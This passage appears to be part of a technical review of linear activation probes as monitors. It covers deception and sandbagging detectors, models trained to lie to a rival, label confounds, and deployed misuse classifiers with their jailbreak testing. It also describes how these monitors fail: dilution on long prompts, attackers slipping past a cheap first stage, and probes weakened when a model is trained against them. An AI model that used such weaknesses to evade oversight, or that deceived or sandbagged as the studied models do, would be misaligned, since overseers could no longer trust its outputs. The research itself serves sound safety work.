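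Probes fitted to the target datasets using only these 100 components reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.95, so the components contained enough information. Yoo and Skapars tested whether role-play could supply the weights. They added components one at a time, choosing whichever most improved the score on labelled target examples, but fitted the weights only to role-play. With about 15 components, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the insider-trading reports, and with about 14, it rose from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging.

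They conclude that a transferable subspace exists and that the ordinary probe fails to find it. This would favour narrow training data as the explanation, but the search could produce some of the gain without a shared feature, because there are about 4 × 10^16 ways to choose 14 components out of 100. Even if the role-play labels were random, each component's weight would have the right sign for sandbagging about half the time, and the search could keep those components. Testing on held-out sandbagging examples doesn't prevent this, because the same signs fit those examples too. Repeating the search with shuffled role-play labels would show how much of the gain can arise this way.

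Their second method avoids the problem because it uses no target data. A language model read the role-play examples at the two extremes of each component, described the contrast, and rated how well it would generalise. Yoo and Skapars ran this twice and kept the 19 components that received the model's highest rating both times. The resulting probe had an AUROC of 0.881 on insider-trading reports, which closes 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the search. On sandbagging, its AUROC was only 0.662, which closes 25% of the gap.

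The first gain is good evidence that role-play contained a useful signal that the ordinary probe had mixed with less useful ones. Choosing the 19 components with the most variance did much worse. The small gain on sandbagging doesn't rule out a separate direction for it. The study covers only one model, one layer and one training set.

### Non-linear detectors and wider training data

If deception had no linear signal, more flexible detectors should do better. Moustafa and colleagues compared logistic regression with a quadratic probe, which can also use products of pairs of activations. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.47 and the quadratic probe 0.42 across four kinds of lie and two depths. On Gemma-2-27B, the quadratic probe did slightly better, with 0.54 against 0.49. Scores this close to chance (0.5) are of little use for monitoring.

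Fresh probes fitted to each dataset averaged 0.93 on Mistral, which suggests that a linear probe is usually enough. The transferred probes averaged activations over the response itself, while the fresh probes read activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive, which may have made deception easier to detect. But a transferred probe that also used the follow-up question averaged only 0.41, so the question did not solve the transfer problem.

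Moustafa and colleagues also varied the lies in the training data, using fabrications, omissions and exaggerations separately and then all three together. The mixture was not the best choice on any test dataset, and in the earlier of the two layers it was the worst on average. Kumar's mixture of styles succeeded, but the new styles in that study still contained the same kind of deception. Moustafa's test lies differed in kind from the training lies, and included denying hazardous knowledge and hiding that the model knows the user's gender.

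A larger study found the same limit in fine-tuned language models, which can compute complicated non-linear functions of the text. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies in 12 settings and trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie that appeared in training, but levelled off at 0.70–0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking the model before fine-tuning. Combining more datasets did not improve transfer. Training on false denials of the ability to draw pictures with text characters transferred relatively well to deliberately bad chess moves, and in both settings the model feigns inability.

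These results suggest that neither a missing linear signal nor narrow training data fully explains the failures. Models could represent different kinds of deception separately, or the labels could be poor. About a quarter of Hopkins and colleagues' labels changed when a stronger model reviewed them. Some of the models may also have been unsure of the answer or playing a role rather than deceiving. If the label covers several different things, more data won't reveal a feature they all share.

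The much larger Qwen3-235B identified the lies with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 when asked directly, so the labels can't be entirely arbitrary. Hopkins and colleagues did not establish whether a linear probe on Qwen3-235B would transfer better than one on Gemma.

Training on more varied data did eventually work for probes that detect whether a statement is true. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which probes fitted to one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new tasks, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. Nobody has yet shown a comparable improvement on unseen kinds of deception. A researcher could look for one by adding one kind of lie to the training data at a time and always testing on kinds left out. Each dataset would also need honest responses with the same instructions, format and subject matter as the deceptive ones. Otherwise, the score could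 rise because the probe had learned to use differences in these rather than detect deception.

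## How can a probe with perfect accuracy measure the wrong thing?

A probe can have perfect accuracy and still measure the wrong thing if two labels agree on every example used to fit it. Suppose every honest response in a dataset also follows the model's instructions, and every lie breaks them. A probe fitted to "honest" and one fitted to "obedient" then get the same labels and end up with the same weights, so we can't tell from the data which property the probe detects. Held-out examples from the same dataset don't help, because the labels agree there too. Dylan Jayabahu calls this complete agreement perfect aliasing in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

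### Two features behind one label

Suppose a layer stores two features, t for the true answer to a question and p for the answer the model is supposed to give, each +1 or −1. The activation is (a·t, c·p), where a and c are their strengths. In honest contexts p equals t, so a difference-of-means probe trained on them points along (a, c). In contexts where the model is supposed to lie, p equals −t and the probe's score becomes (a² − c²)·t. The probe therefore ranks answers backwards in those contexts if p is the stronger feature, and no honest example could reveal this.

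In this example, the direction (1, 0) tracks truth perfectly in both kinds of context, but the training labels don't single it out. This differs from a geometric failure, such as when a concept is the XOR of the features that a layer stores and no hyperplane separates the classes. A more flexible probe or additional honest examples would leave the same ambiguity. Random-label controls can't detect the problem either, because both labels are real properties of the data. Adding examples in which the labels differ does help. If half the fitting data came from contexts where the model is supposed to lie, p would average zero in each class, and the difference of means would point along (1, 0).

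*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described this ambiguity before researchers had probes for deception. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Its developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about the room, using only cases simple enough for people to know the answers. The reporter could learn to translate what the system has computed about the room, or to predict what a person would conclude from the video. Both strategies give the same answers in training and so have the same loss, but only the first would reveal that someone had tampered with the camera.

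Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a similar choice on real probes. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They fitted probes only to Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output give the same labels, and then applied them to Bob's. Probes on middle layers usually followed the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes followed the output. The later layers still contained information about the correct answer, since on hard questions a probe fitted to the correct answers in Bob's prompts had an AUROC of about 0.86 at the final layer, compared with 0.87 for Alice's.

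### A game with an ally and a rival

Jayabahu built a game that makes the competing labels explicit. The system prompt tells the model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt redraws the code on every trial, so that L might mean 0 and K might mean 1. Each trial has four labels:

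| Label | Meaning | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | the bit the model should report | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | 0 for the alphabetically first letter, 1 for the second | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Actual answer | the model's answer, translated back into a bit | depends on the model | depends on the model |

The random code separates the letter from the bit, but truth and the prescribed answer are still equal on every ally trial. A truth probe fitted only to ally trials is therefore also a probe for the prescribed answer.

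This has an exact consequence on rival trials, where the prescribed answer is 1 whenever the secret bit is 0. Switching from one label to the other turns every pair of trials that the probe ranks correctly into one that it ranks wrongly, and the reverse, while ties still count half. Therefore

AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

The AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer summed to 1, within rounding error, in all 751 combinations of experiment and layer. The labels guarantee this sum, so the result only confirms that the code works. A probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for truth therefore has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

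### Opposite scores from the same activations

The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for telling the ally the truth and the rival a falsehood. It gave the rival a false answer on every trial evaluated. Jayabahu fitted one truth probe to ally trials and another to both ally and rival trials, then scored both probes on the same held-out rival trials. At the final layer, the probe fitted only to ally trials had a mean AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The probe fitted to both kinds of trial scored 1.000 in all three runs.

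The table includes several of the other models. "Rewarded" models were trained by reinforcement learning on the game, and "instructed" models were told in the system prompt to deceive rivals.

| Model | False answers to the rival | AUROC, ally-fitted | AUROC, mixed-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, larger training steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
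| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, original settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The mixed-fitted scores show that the model still represented the secret bit. Alone, the ally-fitted scores in the first five rows could suggest that the model had stopped representing the truth or had learned to hide it. The ally-fitted probe also worked at earlier layers. In one Gemma run, its AUROC was down to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27, while the mixed-fitted probe stayed at 1.000 from layer 4 onwards. This resembles the pattern Mallen and colleagues found.

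The last two models gave the rival the same answer every time, which makes them look like half-trained deceivers. The Llama model always reported 1, which is false about half the time because the bit is random. The probes fitted on these two models' ally trials did not invert, although the labels were aliased in exactly the same way. Perfect aliasing therefore makes a probe's meaning ambiguous, but it doesn't determine how the probe will behave on rival trials. In the two-feature example, inversion depends on which feature is stronger.

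The rate of deception doesn't settle this either. An instructed Mistral-7B, in a version of the game without the letter code, lied to the rival every time, yet its ally-fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.970. The model also told the ally the truth only 53% of the time. All the recorded models that told the ally the truth on at least 98% of trials and lied to the rival on at least 99% had inverted probes, with AUROCs of at most 0.056. But when a model plays perfectly, the prescribed answer and the actual answer are also the same label, so the experiment can't show which of them an inverted probe follows.

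### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often compare prompts or training stages by fitting a new probe for each. If the new probe scores differently, the model's activations may have changed, or the fitting may have produced a different direction.

Jayabahu separated these possibilities by giving Llama-3.1-8B 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals, without changing the model's weights. One version served as the reference. Probes refitted on ally trials for each of the other 14 versions had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. The reference probe, applied without refitting, scored 0.875 to 1.000. On one version, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986.

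Under two of the instructions, the model lied to rivals at almost the same rate, 80.3% and 80.5%, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080, so the model's behaviour doesn't explain the low score. A researcher who saw only those two scores might have reported that one instruction suppressed the model's representation of the truth.

A frozen probe can miss a signal that a newly fitted probe finds. Jayabahu took a mixed-fitted probe from the original game and applied it to a version in which the model has to infer the bit. The probe's score fell to 0.282, while a newly fitted probe reached 1.000. Reporting both scores helps show whether the signal is missing or has moved to another direction.

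### What the successful probe may be reading

The system prompt states the secret bit, so the mixed-fitted probe may be reading a copy of the prompt rather than something the model has worked out. Jayabahu tested this with the version that requires inference, where the prompt gives the lengths of two queues and a rule for the bit, such as 1 if the first queue is shorter. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed-fitted probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 at layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This delay is evidence that the probe was not simply reading a copy of the prompt.

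Jayabahu fitted the probe to two wordings of the problem and tested it on two others, where its AUROC was 0.93–0.98 from layer 28 onwards. But in one run of this version, the model deceived the rival on only 54.5% of trials and answered correctly on 73.3% of ally trials. Reinforcement learning failed in three attempts to train models to deceive about a bit they had to infer, so the result for a model that is rewarded for deceiving and does so consistently still comes from a setup where the prompt states the bit.

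The two probes' training sets also differ in more than their labels. The mixed-fitted probe was trained on 700 examples, including rival trials, while the ally-fitted probe was trained on about 350, with no rival trials. Jayabahu did not repeat the comparison with equal numbers of examples, so the result shows that the bit is linearly decodable but not how much of the gain comes from separating the labels.

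The probe's success also does not show that the model uses the direction the probe reads. Adding the mixed-fitted direction to the rewarded Gemma's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested.

The most serious limit for monitoring is that mixed fitting requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, and a developer who suspects a model but has never caught it may have none. The game's answers are also only one token long, and its results don't show that perfect aliasing caused the below-chance results in other deception studies.

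### Reasoning mode or source dataset?

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of perfect aliasing that arose from ordinary research practice. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, each meant to represent one mode of reasoning: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction, the search for the best explanation. A linear probe on layer 32 of 40 identified the mode with 100% accuracy in cross-validation. But each mode came from a single dataset, and the datasets differed in vocabulary, layout and number of answer options. A probe trained to identify the dataset would have had the same labels, and therefore the same accuracy.

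Sahoo and colleagues used three further controls to find out what the probe had learned:

- They fitted a classifier to the number of answer options alone and report 33.3% accuracy, the same as guessing. This is odd, because only the abductive problems had two options. A working classifier could identify all of those and half of the rest, which would give about 67%.
- They restricted the comparison to the two benchmarks with four options. The probe remained nearly perfect, so it did not depend on the option count.
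- They used regression to remove everything in the activations that was predictable from the dataset, the option count and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%.

Sahoo and colleagues take the last result as proof that the probe had read only format. The control can't show this, because removing the effect of the dataset also removes any effect of the reasoning mode. Regressing out the dataset labels makes the average activation nearly the same in all three groups. By the equal-means theorem, a linear probe can then barely improve on a constant prediction, whatever it read before. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed a real signal, and suggest removing only the effects of option count and response length.

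Their other tests measured the model's behaviour. They compared each written solution with descriptions of the three modes, and the closest description matched the intended mode in 42.5% of cases. Three distinct styles would have matched far more often, but with hundreds of problems the result is too far above the 33.3% expected by chance to be luck.

They also had the model retry problems it had got wrong, and tried to shift it from one mode to another by adding the difference between the two modes' average activations. It then solved 40.0% of the problems, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions of the same length. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, which gives a p-value of (5 + 1)/(20 + 1), or 0.286. The test used at most 15 problems, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The study gives good reason to distrust the probe as evidence of separate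 reasoning modes, but it does not show that the model has no such modes.

### Harmful content and harmful phrasing

Labels for harmful intent can be confounded in the same way, and changing the text can show which property a probe detects. Wang and colleagues had a language model replace the dangerous part of harmful prompts while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes that had been nearly perfect on the original data flagged most of these harmless versions as malicious, classifying only 8–37% of them correctly.

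When Wang and colleagues also rephrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, accuracy rose to 83–100%. The probes had relied heavily on how the requests were worded. They also wrongly flagged 40–80% of harmless questions containing words such as "kill", as in killing a Python process. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84–100% accurate on the original datasets, so classifying them required nothing more sophisticated.

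### Experiments that separate the labels

The most direct remedy is to include every combination of the two labels in the fitting data. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) did this for probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. Such probes are usually fitted to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests, which also differ in format. A probe fitted that way to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 94.5% of chat requests as tests when they were rewritten in benchmark format. A probe fitted on all four combinations of purpose and format labelled 7.2% of these rewritten requests as tests.

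The crossed design removed the format shortcut, but the probe could still have learned to recognise each prompt's source, because all the ordinary requests came from the ShareGPT collection and all the test questions came from other datasets. The probe labelled every informal test question correctly, even though these were just the opening lines of dialogues from a benchmark and give a reader little sign of a test.

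A second design keeps the context fixed and changes only the answer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions both as a helpful assistant and in roles such as a flat-earther. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an assistant, even if it fit the role. In the original data, the system prompt alone reveals which answers are false, so the researchers also placed the true and false answers under the same role prompt.

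They also built a test in which truth and obedience conflict. The model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appears in round brackets, while the wrong answer, 11, appears in square brackets. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Different system prompts | Same role prompt | Truth opposed to obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, paired instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
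| Apollo, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The researchers trained the new probe on true and false statements, plus questions for which the system prompt required the wrong answer. They labelled the answers by factual correctness, so in part of the training data the true answers went against the prompt. The probe's perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising. The second column is better evidence because the probe had not seen those roles, although the true answers there also went against the prompt.

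This approach may help a developer who has no examples of spontaneous deception, since anyone can write questions with instructions to answer wrongly. But it separates only the labels the developer thought of. On Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up-question probe was nearly perfect on all three of the researchers' tests for known confounders. It scored only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a role prompt, so a property those tests didn't cover must have caused its errors.

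A probe that works on a new subject may still be reading a confounder, because confounders can transfer too. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) studied answers on which a model's own judgement conflicts with the facts. Probes fitted to correctness often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Lu then estimated separate directions for correctness and self-judgement. The self-judgement direction transferred between mathematics and factual recall in all four models, while the correctness direction scored below chance in every case.

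Most datasets have labels that agree often but not always, and researchers can measure how often before fitting anything. In Apollo's design, the label records whether the instruction was deceptive. If a model answers equally many questions under each instruction, Jayabahu shows that this label matches "the model lied" in a share of cases equal to

½ · [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive one]

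In the secret-bit game, Llama-3.1-8B lied to the rival 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so labeling trials by instruction and labeling them by whether the model lied gave the same result on 78.5% of trials. Researchers can use the other 21.5% to test which label a probe follows. Getting at least 25 such conflicts requires about 500 examples at 95% agreement and about 2,500 at 99%. At 100% agreement there are no conflicts, however many examples are collected, so the researcher has to change how the data are made.

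## What can a monitor built from linear probes be relied on to do?

Even a probe that measures the right thing will raise mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model writes a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive. A probe with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, roughly what Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues first reported for deception, catches 95 of the 100. It also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 honest responses, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct.

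Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

odds that a flagged response is deceptive = odds before the flag × detection rate / false-positive rate

Here the odds before the flag are 1 to 9,999. The flag multiplies them by 95, which gives about 1 to 105. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a flag would multiply the odds by 9,500, and about half of all flags would be correct. But this assumes that the probe still catches 95 of the 100 deceptive responses, and a stricter threshold usually misses more of them. If the scores of honest and deceptive responses follow normal distributions with the same spread, the same probe gives these results:

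| False-positive rate | Deceptive responses caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 81 | about 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 60 | about 100 | 37% |

This probe has an AUROC of 0.998. Even in the last row, a single flag would be poor grounds for suspending an account, though it is a good reason to check the response again.

A false-positive rate this low is also hard to measure. A developer who sees no false alarms among 30,000 harmless responses can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.01%, if the responses are a random sample of the traffic.

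### Detecting requests for cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on harmful requests. They tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using activations from a layer halfway through the model. This is difficult because attackers, defenders and ordinary programmers ask similar questions. The training set had only 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short.

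The test data differed from the training data in several ways:

- Some prompts were extremely long, with a short request placed before, after or among whole repositories of public code. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.
- Some conversations began innocently and became malicious over several turns. The training set contained only 41 malicious conversations.
- Some attack prompts included known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards.
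- In others, Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten the attack as a natural part of a story.

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted error on separate validation data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, while a false alarm on a harmless security question counted less than half as much as a missed attack. The last column of the table uses similar weights on the test data.

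| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Known jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 2.38% |
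| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 2.04% |

### Why averaging fails on long prompts

The averaging probe missed 99% of the long attacks but only 14% of the short ones. Suppose harmless tokens score −1 on average and the tokens in a 100-token harmful passage average +5. The passage then raises the average score of an n-token prompt by 600/n. In a 200-token prompt this is 3 points, which is easy to detect. In a 900,000-token prompt it is less than 0.001, and ordinary differences between codebases will hide it.

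Taking the highest token score avoids the dilution, since the passage still scores +5 however long the prompt is. But a longer prompt contains more harmless tokens that could score high by accident. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 1 − e^(−0.9), or 59%, chance of raising a false alarm.

The second linear probe in the table updates a running score at each token, giving equal weight to the new token's score and the previous running score, and reports the highest value reached. It was trained the same way as the averaging probe, so its improvement on long attacks comes from the pooling rule. It also flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security, which makes it useless as the only check.

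An attention probe learns how much each token should count. In its simplest form, the score is

score = Σ e^(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ e^(q·y_j)

where y_j is the activation at token j after a small neural network has transformed it, v scores the token and q sets its weight. This delays the dilution without preventing it. If each of the 100 harmful tokens gets e^5, or about 148, times the weight of a harmless one, the passage has 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but less than 2% in one of 900,000. Kramár and colleagues describe the problem with attention probes as too many false alarms on long prompts. Their results show the opposite for the basic version, which raised no false alarms there and missed 88% of the attacks, as dilution would predict.

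Training on long prompts fixed this but took 22 times the resources. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected needs only short training examples. It takes the attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and reports the highest one, so only nearby text can dilute a harmful passage's score. An automated search, in which a language model proposed and revised about 2,500 probe designs, also found designs that use maximums, with a weighted error as low as 2.53%.

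The best probes in this study are not linear, because they transform each activation before scoring it, but a linear probe could use the windows too.

### Cost and error beside a language model

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a prompted language model. Its weighted error of 2.64% is close to the 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and lower than the 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. Kramár and colleagues describe the performance as "comparable", which is fair given the wide uncertainty. Their table doesn't support their claim elsewhere that their best probe outperforms all the language models.

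The selected probe and Flash had similar totals but made different mistakes. The probe missed 26% of the malicious conversations and 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 14% and 21%. The probe did better on known jailbreaks and on harmless security questions, of which it flagged 6.7% and Flash flagged 14.1%. It also flagged fewer of the harmless conversations about security, 11.5% compared with 19.7%, but these percentages imply that there were only 61 such conversations, so the difference is five conversations.

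The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, or 7,000 per million. If attacks are rare, a developer who blocks every flagged prompt will refuse many more harmless users than attackers.

### Passing doubtful cases to a costlier classifier

Developers can reduce this problem with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks every prompt and a more expensive one checks only some of them. Kramár and colleagues gave the probe two thresholds. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the higher one, and sends the rest to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the 8% of prompts the probe was least certain about, the weighted error was lower than for the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting still had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, most of the error bars overlap, so the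 saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found the same advantage in a different task, detecting high-stakes conversations. Sending the probe's least certain cases to a language model worked better than using either alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe. Some words caused the probes to flag low-stakes conversations as high-stakes, and a second classifier that reads the text may not share that weakness.

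A simpler cascade has one threshold and escalates everything above it. In the example with a million responses, suppose the first stage escalates 99% of the deceptive responses and 5% of the honest ones, and the second stage has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. If the two stages' errors are unrelated, the cascade catches 94 deceptive responses and raises about 500 false alarms, and the second stage, which takes more compute, runs on only 5% of the traffic. In practice, both stages may well flag the same harmless question about malware, which would lead to more false alarms.

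Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that an attacker who fools the weak first-stage classifier never has to face the strong second-stage one. They tested probes on prompts that sought help with biological weapons. Using a probe as the first stage cut computing costs more than tenfold with little loss of performance, but nobody had tried to attack the probe directly.

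### Probes in deployed safeguards

Cunningham later worked on the system that Anthropic built for production. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how it screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is writing. If the score crosses a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the conversation. The final score is

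0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

so the probe still has a say after escalation. In tests, the probe's errors were less correlated with those of an external classifier than two external classifiers' errors were with each other, which explains why combining them helps.

The probe reads all the model's layers at once, and it performed worse with fewer layers. It still takes very little compute. For a 27-billion-parameter model, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

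Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weight the training loss towards the points where the probe's harm scores are highest. The probe then incurs almost no penalty for scoring a harmless opening as harmless.

Anthropic ran a month-long trial of the system on real traffic, starting December 1, 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Even if every flag was wrong, the false-positive rate would be barely higher than 0.05%. In about 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat the system, testers found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is strong evidence that the whole system resists those attacks, but it does not show how well the probe would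 do by itself. In an earlier comparison, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic extended probes to cyber misuse in February 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), the company warned that blocking suspicious traffic "will create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work".

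OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a related design for the two larger models in that family, Sol and Terra. When classifiers on the activations indicate that a harmful answer may be coming, the system stops showing the response to the user while it runs a separate check. The system then either blocks the response or resumes showing it. Activation classifiers also help identify conversations about biology or cybersecurity, which a language model trained to apply the safety policy then judges. OpenAI does not specify whether these classifiers are linear.

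On deliberately difficult test sets, the combined system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate with these figures, so they can't be used in the base-rate formula. In every round of testing, the UK's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity tasks, often within hours. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and labels, which real attackers cannot. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak they reported, but the institute expects to find more.

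OpenAI also looks for patterns across an account's activity. Several flags on one account are stronger evidence than a single flag, but they are not independent, because a security researcher who asks harmless questions about malware all day could set off the same false alarm many times. OpenAI and Anthropic both combine their classifiers with refusal training, later review of flagged activity and special access for some users. Developers partly choose how much these safeguards inconvenience legitimate users. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set its cybersecurity classifiers to block more harmless requests than before to miss fewer dangerous ones, though it does not say whether those classifiers are probes.

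All these uses of activations target misuse by people. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers for unauthorised actions by the model itself, but these check the model's written reasoning and actions. The success of misuse probes is therefore little evidence that a probe could catch a deceptive model in deployment, especially since deception probes transfer poorly to new kinds of lies.

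### What to test before relying on a probe

If the probe does no better on new examples than the same probe refitted to randomly shuffled labels, the developer has no evidence that it works. Doing better shows only that the activations are related to the labels in some way, possibly through punctuation or subject matter.

**Held-out sources.** Holding out an entire dataset from training is a harder test than holding out some examples from each dataset. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests probes for malicious prompts only on benchmarks that supplied none of their training data. The probes did better when a short instruction to classify the prompt was added after it and they read the activation at the end of that instruction. Using the real category names, "malicious" and "benign", instead of placeholders improved detection at low false-positive rates.

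A good result on several held-out sources is evidence that the probe will work on similar ones, but an attacker can keep trying until an input gets past it. The sources also stop being held out once a developer uses them to choose between probes. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues used only validation data to choose among 100 random starting points for each probe. Another starting point would often have done much better on the test data, so even a separate validation set is an imperfect guide to which probe will do best.

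If a non-linear probe does much better on new data, the activations contain information that the linear probe has missed. The developer should first check that the linear probe was trained with suitable settings. When Kramár and colleagues tested their methods on 12 public datasets, their own linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while a linear probe trained by ordinary logistic regression in earlier work had reached 0.944 and their best designs reached 0.975. Most of the apparent advantage of the non-linear designs came from training settings that did not suit a linear probe. The same problem may have affected the linear probes in the Gemini comparison. If both kinds of probe fail, the signal may be absent, or the training data may be too narrow for either to find it.

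**Equality of class means.** The equal-means theorem is about the true averages, so the developer can't apply it just by looking at the distance between the two sample averages. With 300 examples per class and 4,096 independent dimensions of variance 1, the expected squared distance is 2 × 4,096/300, or about 27, even if the true means are identical. A better test is to find the direction between the averages on half the data, then measure the difference along it on the other half. If the means are equal, that difference should be close to zero. A clear difference shows that a linear signal exists, though it may be too weak to use. Finding no difference is less conclusive, because a small sample can miss a weak signal.

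A probe meant to detect harmful intent may instead detect something that usually accompanies it, such as attack-like phrasing. If the fitting data include cases where the two disagree, such as harmless requests phrased like attacks, and the probe labels new cases of this kind correctly, the developer can rule out that alternative, but not alternatives that nobody thought of.

The developer should repeat these tests whenever the model changes, because new training can move the directions that a probe reads. Training a model against a probe can also make that probe unreliable. The developer can then best estimate how many alarms to expect by running the monitor on live traffic without acting on its flags, as Anthropic did. To estimate how many harmful exchanges the monitor misses, people must also review a sample of the exchanges it did not flag. If only one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a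 random sample of 10,000 will contain about one harmful exchange.
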